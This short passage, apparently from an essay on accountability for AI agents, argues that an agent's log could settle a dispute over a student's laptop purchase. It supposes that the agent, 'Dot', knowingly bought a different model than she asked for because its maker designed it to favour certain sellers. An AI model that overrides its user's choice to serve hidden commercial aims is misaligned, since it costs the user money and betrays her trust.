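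The log would be more useful in an ordinary dispute, such as the one over the student's laptop. It could show whether her Dot misread the name of the laptop model she wanted, or recognised it and chose another because the company that made the Dot had designed it to favour certain sellers. A judge could use that to decide whether she or the company should bear the loss of 150.
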